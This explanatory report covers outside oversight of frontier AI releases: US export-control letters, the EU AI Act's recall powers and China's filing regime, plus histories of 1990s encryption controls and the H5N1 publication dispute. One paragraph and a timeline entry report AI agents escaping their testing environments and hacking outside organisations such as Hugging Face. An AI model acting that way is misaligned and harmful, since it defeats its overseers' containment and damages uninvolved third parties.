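# How Governments, Safety Institutes and Independent Reviewers Can Delay or Block the Release of an AI Model

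## What it means for an outsider to stop a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each usually decides when to release its own. No US statute requires them to get a licence first. But governments, public testing institutes and independent reviewers have found ways to delay releases or attach conditions to them. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led to the takedown of two Anthropic models.

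"Release" here means making a model available outside the company, whether to selected partners, to all customers, or by publishing its weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model). An outsider trying to stop a release may want to keep the model inside the company, limit who gets it, delay it by some weeks for testing, or have it withdrawn after release. How much of this is possible depends on how far the release has gone.

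### The stages of a release

Every model starts in internal use. Staff test it and often use it for the company's own code and research, and people outside may not know that it exists. A limited preview may follow, in which a few chosen organisations get access before everyone else. With general availability, any customer can reach the model through an app or through an interface that lets other software send it requests. During both preview and general availability, the company normally hosts the model, which means that it runs on servers the company owns or rents and users see only its output. Some companies also publish open weights, which Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define as parameters that the public can download. A company may also skip stages, for instance by publishing weights without a preview.

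The step from hosting a model to publishing its weights matters most for an outsider. A company can stop new use of a hosted model by closing an account, blocking a country, adding a filter or switching the model off, though customers keep the text and code they already have. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run copies on machines the company doesn't control, and deleting the original file doesn't affect those copies. An outsider worried about a hosted model can therefore wait for evidence from real use and still act on it, but a decision about open weights has to come before publication, based on tests alone.

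Qiao and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, make a similar distinction by type of harm. Where harm spreads fast and is hard to reverse, they want models tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, which may then be postponed, and they want developers to remain able to roll a model back or shut it down. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses both abilities.

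Harm can also start during internal use, before a model is released. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Because the harm came from testing, a power that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

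### Kinds of outside power, from weakest to strongest

Outsiders hold very different kinds of power over these stages. In rising order of force, they are:

1. Information: the outsider learns what a model can do but has no say in what happens next. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements with five companies that allow it to evaluate models before the public gets them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
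2. Advice: the outsider gives a finding or recommendation that the company may ignore. An evaluator whom a company has invited in may write that the safeguards are too weak, and the company may launch the next morning anyway.
3. Request: an official asks for a delay or a narrower launch without citing any legal duty. OpenAI faced a request of this kind in 2026, to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages.
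4. Contractual right: the company has promised something in an agreement, and the other party can hold it to that promise. A business partner might insist on a clause under which a joint product ships only after a joint safety review.
5. Power to halt: someone can stop the release without the consent of the company's management. A safety committee that does not answer to the chief executive could hold a model back until its members are satisfied.
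6. Order under an older statute: a government applies a law that legislators wrote for other purposes, with that law's penalties behind it. The Commerce Department used export controls in this way against Anthropic in June 2026.

This ranking is based on what the outsider could enforce if the company refused, which can differ greatly from what happens in practice. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (18 June 2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in Washington, made up of company-specific interventions and voluntary frameworks with few published standards. A request puts more pressure on a company when it comes from a government that also buys AI systems and can sign an export order. Axios judged that the order against Anthropic was "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually extend to other companies. This is usually called de facto licensing, which means that companies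 wait for government approval although no law requires it.

### Where binding release law begins

The European Union has binding law on frontier models, but it does not make companies wait for approval before a release. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

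Enforcement is still at an early stage. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that Brussels could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to say this in connection with actual incidents. By 6 December, according to Stanciuc, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks, but had only sent questions and was still assessing the answers. It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. It exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it covers models that escape during testing.

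China comes closer to requiring approval before launch. A generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing with the internet regulator, or a simpler local registration if it only calls a model that someone else has already filed. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026), compared with 748 filed services at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The regulator may take down a public service that has not filed, and app stores must check that a service has filed before listing it (Chambers and Partners, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time there to two months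 (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The requirement applies only to services for the public, so a company does not have to file a model that only its own staff use.

### The case for and against an outside say

Much of the damage from a bad release would fall on people who had no part in the decision. The summer's break-outs were a small example of this kind of harm, since Hugging Face and three other organisations suffered intrusions that began in someone else's test. Outsiders therefore have a stake, although the break-outs support oversight of testing more directly than a veto over launches.

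Another problem is that companies assess their own work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the heaviest duties under European law rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims itself, including the results of safety evaluations. Even an honest company may read an ambiguous test result in the way that lets it keep its launch date.

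Competition makes this worse. Uuk also relays a Financial Times report that Brussels has warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. A company that delays a release by three months on its own gives its rivals three months to gain ground, so even managers who would like more testing have a reason not to ask for it. An outsider who holds every company to the same standard removes that disadvantage. But this argument supports rules that bind everyone, because if an official asks one company to wait but not its competitors, the cautious company is worse off than before.

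Delaying a release also does harm, because people who would have used the model go without it. Some of them may be working on safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Withdrawing a model can be more harmful than delaying it, because customers have already built on the product. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's readiness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" undercut its own programme for exporting American AI.

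Many of the outsiders also lack the expertise for the job. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites the advocacy group Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people on this work by 2030. In the United States, CAISI reportedly pushed out a new director after four days, and Axios found that the White House was losing technical knowledge as people left. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they studied had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment. A reviewer who cannot follow the evidence may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and will have trouble telling which mistake they have made.

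An official who can stop a release for safety reasons can also stop one to punish a critic or help a rival, and if the reasons stay secret, outsiders can't tell which happened. Axios observed that without clear rules, companies end up "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". That worry is understandable in Anthropic's case, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed his disdain for the company.

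Better staffing, published criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer the objections about expertise and politics, which concern how a power works rather than whether it should exist. Even an ideal reviewer would still cause delay. How much that should count depends largely on whether the company could correct a mistake later. If a reviewer wrongly holds up a hosted model for two months, the loss is roughly two months of use, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall them. The argument for giving outsiders a say is therefore stronger for open weights than for a limited preview, at least where the capabilities are about the same.

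### Five questions to ask of each case

Arrangements that look alike on paper can work very differently, and five questions help to tell them apart. The first is who may act, since authority may belong to an office or only to a person who happens to have influence at the time. The second is what triggers an intervention, which determines whether a company can anticipate it. The third is what the outsider can ask for, which ranges from a document to full withdrawal. The fourth is what happens if the company refuses. This separates a recommendation from an order, though the consequence may be a lost contract or a minister's anger rather than a fine. The fifth is whether anyone can review the decision and correct it if it was mistaken or spiteful.

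The EU's rules are a useful example because the answers are public. The answers below are based on the text of Article 93 and, for the fines, on Christoph's account.

| Question | Answer under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| What triggers action? | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern"; for withdrawal or recall, only the general test that the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
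| What can the outsider ask? | Documents, access to the model, compliance with the Act, risk reduction, and restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| What follows a refusal? | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can review the decision? | The Court of Justice of the European Union |

### Timeline, 2024 to late 2026

- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic enter testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI.
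- April 2024: China's internet regulator begins to publish its list of filed generative AI services.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- By mid-June 2026: Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary US government review of some advanced models.
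- Second week of June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic, which leads to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models.
- July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, a launch listed in Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect.
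- 24 August 2026: The EU AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.
- 11 September 2026: A Commission spokesperson names recall as a possible measure.
- October 2026: The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks.
- 20 November 2026: China's internet regulator reports 1,245 filed services.
- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

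## Export licensing of dual-use technology and the case of encryption

US officials could use export control to stop companies from sharing technology long before frontier models existed, and the Commerce Department drew on that power for its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Export control covers dual-use items, which are goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. A company needs a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad, and wilfully exporting without one carries up to 20 years in prison. In the 1990s the government required these licences for encryption software, which was easy to copy and which both ordinary businesses and hostile governments wanted.

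### How Commerce decides on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system and publishes the Commerce Control List, whose entries describe items by technical properties, such as a chip's computing performance or a machine tool's accuracy. An exporter first classifies its product by finding the entry that fits, then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. A company that isn't sure can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under its regulation *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. Even an unlisted product may need a licence because of its use. For example, BIS's *Control Policy* rules restrict exports to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

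The application describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS assesses how reliable each party is, using any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. The deadlines date from Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

Suppose that a company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory abroad. Commerce, State and Energy are in favour, but Defense suspects that the tool will end up making missile parts and fights the sale as far as it can. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the calendar runs like this:

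| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0 | BIS registers the application |
| 10 June | 9 | BIS has checked the classification and refers the case to the other departments |
| 10 July | 39 | Recommendations are due, and Defense recommends denial |
| 24 July | 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides to approve |
| 29 July | 58 | Defense appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
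| 9 August | 69 | The committee, made up of assistant secretaries, votes to approve |
| 14 August | 74 | The Defense Secretary appeals to the Export Administration Review Board |
| 25 August | 85 | The board, made up of department heads, votes to approve |
| 30 August | 90 | The Defense Secretary appeals to the President |

Few cases go this far, partly because objecting takes effort. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. A Senate-confirmed official must sign its first appeal, and the department's head must sign any later ones. A department that sends no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection, so an undecided department doesn't hold up the sale.

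A decision can take longer than the 90 days, however, because the limit excludes time that BIS spends waiting for missing information, checking the buyer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government, and the President has no deadline. Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) describes a survey by the US-China Business Council in which many companies reported long delays, and 82 per cent of these companies said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want licences, but a company can lose a customer through delay even if it eventually gets the licence.

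BIS can also approve a sale with conditions. For instance, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on advanced chips for China limits shipments of a product to half the volume its maker sells for use in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely.

A refusal starts a second set of deadlines. If the Operating Committee's chair had sided with Defense on 24 July and no department had appealed, BIS would have had to write to the company by 29 July. Such a letter must give the legal basis, as much of the reasoning as national security allows, and any changes that might allow approval. The company would then have had 20 days, until 18 August, to respond. Unless BIS reversed its decision, the denial would have become final on 12 September, and the company would have had until 27 October to appeal.

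Under the bureau's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company's appeal against a refusal goes to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The Under Secretary must decide "within a reasonable time", and the decision is final. The export normally stays blocked in the meantime. The other departments can take a dispute to the President, but the company can only ask the agency that refused it to reconsider.

### Letters and deemed exports

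Changing the published list is slow and gives buyers time to stockpile. BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The letter can target particular buyers or destinations, or the activities of US citizens and companies, according to the law-firm summary *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces the power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce require a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

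Commerce has mostly used these letters for chips going to China. In late August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, that they needed licences to sell their most advanced products there. About six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a public rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in which it also used its informing power to tell all "U.S. persons" that they needed a licence to help develop or produce certain chips in China. A trade lawyer said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) that the letters were becoming more common as a way to get ahead of slower rulemaking on new technologies.

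In April 2025 another notice stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. When the government can go beyond its own list, a company that obeys every published rule may still be barred from shipping. BIS has the same tool in its separate rules on connected vehicles. *"Is-informed" notices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows it to notify importers and manufacturers individually or through a public notice.

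The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A chip maker in Arizona may therefore need a licence to show controlled production methods to a Chinese engineer on its own staff. Permanent residents are exempt. BIS can also relax the rule where it would do too much damage. For example, US companies may share most encryption technology with foreign employees for internal work without a review, except with nationals of a few embargoed countries.

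The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control AI models through the published list. In January 2025 its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Commerce Department never enforced the framework. In May 2025 it announced that it would drop the rule, and it formally did so in November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

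### Encryption, from munition to 30-day wait

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of most strong encryption under the same rules as weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want unbreakable codes to spread. Companies could easily get export permission only for weak products, typically with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key is one of about a trillion possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore shipped a strong version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

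In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list, but his order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, allowed for controls that encouraged "key recovery", a system in which someone other than the user holds a way to unlock the messages. Companies that promised to build key recovery could export 56-bit products in the meantime. Few customers wanted a product that let someone else unlock their messages. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke 56-bit encryption by finding a key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

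Meanwhile, researchers took the government to court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to demand a licence before someone speaks.

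In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the majority objected to the licensing procedure itself, which the Commerce Department ran by then. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the courts could not properly review a refusal. There was a 90-day limit, but it did not bind the President, to whom a case could be referred, and the internal appeal had no fixed end. The procedure therefore fell short of the Supreme Court's 1965 standard for film licensing, which required short deadlines and prompt judicial review. The appeals court soon agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding precedent.

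Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that code mainly performs functions rather than expressing ideas. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment does protect source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the licensing rules. It said the government can regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough, and it sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had just changed.

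In January 2000, the United States began allowing companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a one-time technical review, and anyone could post free source code online after notifying the government. Companies could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, answered exporters' questions about the new retail category and when the 30-day review period began.

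The lawsuits probably helped persuade the government to relax its export controls on encryption, but commercial pressure seems to have mattered more. In June 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could show Congress the sales they were losing, and a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have lifted most of the controls. That September, while the Bernstein case was awaiting rehearing, the White House announced that it would relax them.

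Critics conclude that controls on software mainly hurt the country that imposes them, since foreign buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. They add that the controls weakened security long afterward. Many web servers kept supporting the old export-grade encryption for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers used two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, to show that an eavesdropper could force modern connections to use its weak keys. Defenders answer that the controls were meant to keep strong encryption from becoming the default in ordinary products, not to keep it from a determined enemy, and that this worked for much of the 1990s. Both sides can be right, since the controls gave the government some years of easier eavesdropping but harmed others. The argument about foreign supply depends on how fast others can build an equivalent. A few good programmers could do that for encryption, but building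 a frontier model takes far more money and computing power.

Encryption exports still face a lighter form of review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) dropped the 30-day wait for most mass-market products and let makers classify these products themselves. The wait still applies to the more sensitive items listed in the Bureau's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* (15 CFR 740.17), including high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, tools for breaking into networks, and cryptographic libraries that other developers build into their own products.

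A company files a classification request with technical details and may export the product after 30 days unless BIS has told it that the product is ineligible. It can sell to most customers in a list of mainly allied countries from the day it files. BIS can pause the 30-day period by putting the request on hold, and it can ask for more information even after the period ends. The company must file a new request if it changes the cryptography, but not for a routine patch. The reviewer works at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, so the NSA still gets an early look at new products. The 2026 US framework for AI models also uses a 30-day window.

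### Who steers the reviewer

The Commerce Department both promotes and controls American exports. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020) reports that the balance between national security and export competitiveness has been controversial for decades. One way to avoid this conflict would be to give licensing to an agency that does not promote exports. The Obama administration included a single licensing agency among its reform goals but never made a specific proposal for one.

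Industry also advises Commerce directly on where to set the limits, through technical advisory committees with many members from the companies that make the controlled products. These members often understand the technology better than officials do, but their employers gain or lose money depending on the advice. Some legislators see such committees partly as a way to fix bad licensing. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill to reform BIS licensing that provides for their formation.

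Approval rates have often been high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that Commerce had approved 822 deemed-export licences in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. Over about five months, Commerce granted more than nine in ten applications to supply the Chinese chip maker SMIC and 69 per cent of those to supply the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in 2021. Both companies were on a US trade blacklist.

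These numbers don't prove capture, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, and many approvals come with conditions. But the GAO found in 2002 that Commerce staff did not regularly visit firms to check whether they were meeting those conditions. In 2006 it reported that BIS had never systematically evaluated whether its controls were achieving their purpose, and that 147 parties of concern were missing from the watchlist it used to screen applications. These failures look as much like a shortage of staff and attention as favouritism, but both would help a company seeking an easy approval.

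Licensing looks stricter in more recent figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS received applications to send about 3.4 million AI chips to China and approved 880,000, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). That is roughly a quarter, though some of the rest may have been awaiting a decision.

Pressure can also come from the top of the government. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences, which gave the government a financial interest in granting them. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders allege that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and deputies interfered with enforcement, leading investigators to turn to the FBI.

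One disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia that investigators suspected of smuggling chips into China. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account of an email that Nvidia's general counsel sent the investigators in August 2025. The lawyer wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators refused a meeting, and a Commerce official told the Times that Kessler had instructed them to follow procedure strictly. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

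In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) presented this as a normal handover, after Commerce had opened the case in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025. They added that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The evidence of interference so far comes mostly from unnamed insiders and concerns investigations rather than licences. Still, as Under Secretary, Kessler also decides licence appeals, so a company with access to him has access to the official who makes the final decision. For industry as a whole, however, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce now puts more weight on enforcement and engages less with companies. A large firm with contacts in the department could do well under these conditions while smaller exporters struggle to get an answer.

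### Accountability without ordinary judicial review

A company that believes Commerce has treated it unfairly has little chance of proving it in court. Normally, a business can ask a federal judge to overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or breaks the agency's own procedures. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from this review. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), also exempts Commerce from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and invite comments. The exceptions mainly concern penalties. Clinton's 1995 order gives applicants no enforceable rights either, so a company can't sue because its case has passed the 90-day deadline.

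A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce has exceeded its authority under the statute. The government may then show the judge classified evidence that the company cannot see. Supporters of the exemption argue that judges are poorly placed to weigh intelligence and that lawsuits would delay urgent controls. That argument is fair for a shipment of missile parts but weaker for software and scientific knowledge, where refusing a license can also silence someone. The Bernstein majority counted the lack of judicial review against the whole licensing scheme.

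That leaves Congress as the main outside check. The President must notify two committees before amending the export regulations, but this duty does not seem to cover an "is informed" letter, which doesn't amend them. Members can demand information afterwards. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to require records on the enforcement of chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). The 2026 chip figures are public only because a committee chairman chose to release confidential licence data under the Export Control Reform Act, after BIS had already approved the 880,000 chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

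## The request to withhold bird flu research, 2011–2012

In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu. Unlike companies that ignored the encryption controls of the 1990s, the journals did not risk prosecution if they refused. The US government dropped the request four months later. Meanwhile the Dutch government applied export law to one of the papers.

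The H5N1 virus rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, cautions that the true death rate was probably much lower, because the figures cover only confirmed cases. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. They wanted to learn whether a pandemic strain could arise in nature. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both projects.

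### From the first recommendation to publication

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It had handled contested flu research before, in 2005, when its members agreed that journals should publish two papers on the virus behind the 1918 pandemic.

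This time the members voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, agreed. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, HHS gave the authors and editors these "non-binding recommendations", and the government began work on a secure way to share the full details with people who needed them.

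Board members defended the decision in *Science* on 31 January 2012. Their article was reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They acknowledged that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and skills of unknown attackers. But they considered the possible harm unusually large, and greater than the benefit of publishing everything.

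The World Health Organization (WHO) was also worried about misuse, but it wanted to protect a framework that its member states had adopted in May 2011 after years of negotiation. Under the framework, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples, and countries that receive the samples share the benefits of the research. On 30 December the WHO warned that the H5N1 work must not undermine it.

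On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would suspend certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days. The pause, which *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* attributes to a group of 40 researchers, lasted a year. It applied to new experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers. In February the papers' authors presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting, and the participants recommended publishing the papers in full.

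The authors then revised their manuscripts, and HHS called the board back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications. On 20 April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*, the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

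### Why the board changed its mind

The board still thought both papers could be misused, but the majority now judged that neither would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Enemark notes that in Fouchier's experiment, none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had died.

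The majority also saw more benefit in publishing. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise threatening strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Countries where H5N1 was circulating might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be hiding health information from them.

Clearer data are a good reason to revise an estimate of risk, but the board could have foreseen in December that other countries would resent the omissions. It seems to have fully considered that resentment only after the international discussions.

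The six dissenters opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. They thought his virus spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would be immediately useful to someone who meant harm. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits of publishing Fouchier's results. Viruses in nature might evolve along other paths, and health workers looking for the published mutations could miss more important ones. The dissenters thought surveillance was too weak to catch an easily spreading flu before it had spread. The members still disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would let a reader do after questioning both him and Kawaoka in person.

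### Who informed the board

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota and one of the six, thought NIH had steered the meeting. In a letter that leaked in April, he wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, gives the details in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

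His most serious complaint was about conflicts of interest. The experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research, so the board's decision would affect their laboratories. He also wrote that the board had heard from nobody doing front-line work against H5N1, who could have said whether publication would help. He considered the classified security briefing close to useless, partly because it ignored the risk that careless scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

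Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge of bias. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that members had received a draft agenda on 21 March and that NIH had found no comments from him on it. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had spoken for those who track and control the virus, and that many members had told her the security briefing was helpful. As for disinterested expertise, she said the government had chosen the board's own members for their ability to give impartial advice.

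Patterson's reply is more convincing on the agenda than on the conflict of interest. A board can hardly avoid consulting people who do similar experiments, since they usually know best how hard an experiment is to repeat, but it can also look for specialists with less at stake. NIH, whose staff organised the board's meetings, had its own interest. It had paid for both studies, and a finding that the results were too dangerous to publish would have reflected badly on that decision. But there is no evidence that this changed anyone's vote, and the board had voted unanimously in December, under the same arrangement, to withhold the details.

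### Nowhere to send the missing details

The board could only advise, so its recommendations worked only if researchers and editors followed them. Scientists who depend on NIH grants have good reason not to defy NIH. Editors also had to consider how Congress might react. In 2002, after *Science* published a paper on making poliovirus in the laboratory, a congressman proposed a resolution accusing the journal of helping terrorists.

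Both journals reacted cautiously to the request but suggested they might comply, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Their editors objected that flu researchers and health officials would need the full methods. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, later explained that the journal's default was to publish in full because there was no way to get the information to those researchers and officials.

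The government did not build a secure channel for sharing the methods in time. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, and the board warned that many of the difficulties were legal. The group was also large. Fouchier estimated that he could have shared his findings with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many people in dozens of countries. By spring, the people discussing it had concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. That left a practical choice between publishing everything and withholding the methods from everyone, including the people trying to prevent a pandemic. The board urged the government to keep working on a secure channel because it expected riskier results soon.

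### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could use European Union export rules, which require a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, even by email. The list covered H5N1. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that detailed information about the virus needed an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). No European government had ever required a researcher to get an export permit before submitting a paper to an international journal. The maximum penalty for going ahead without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

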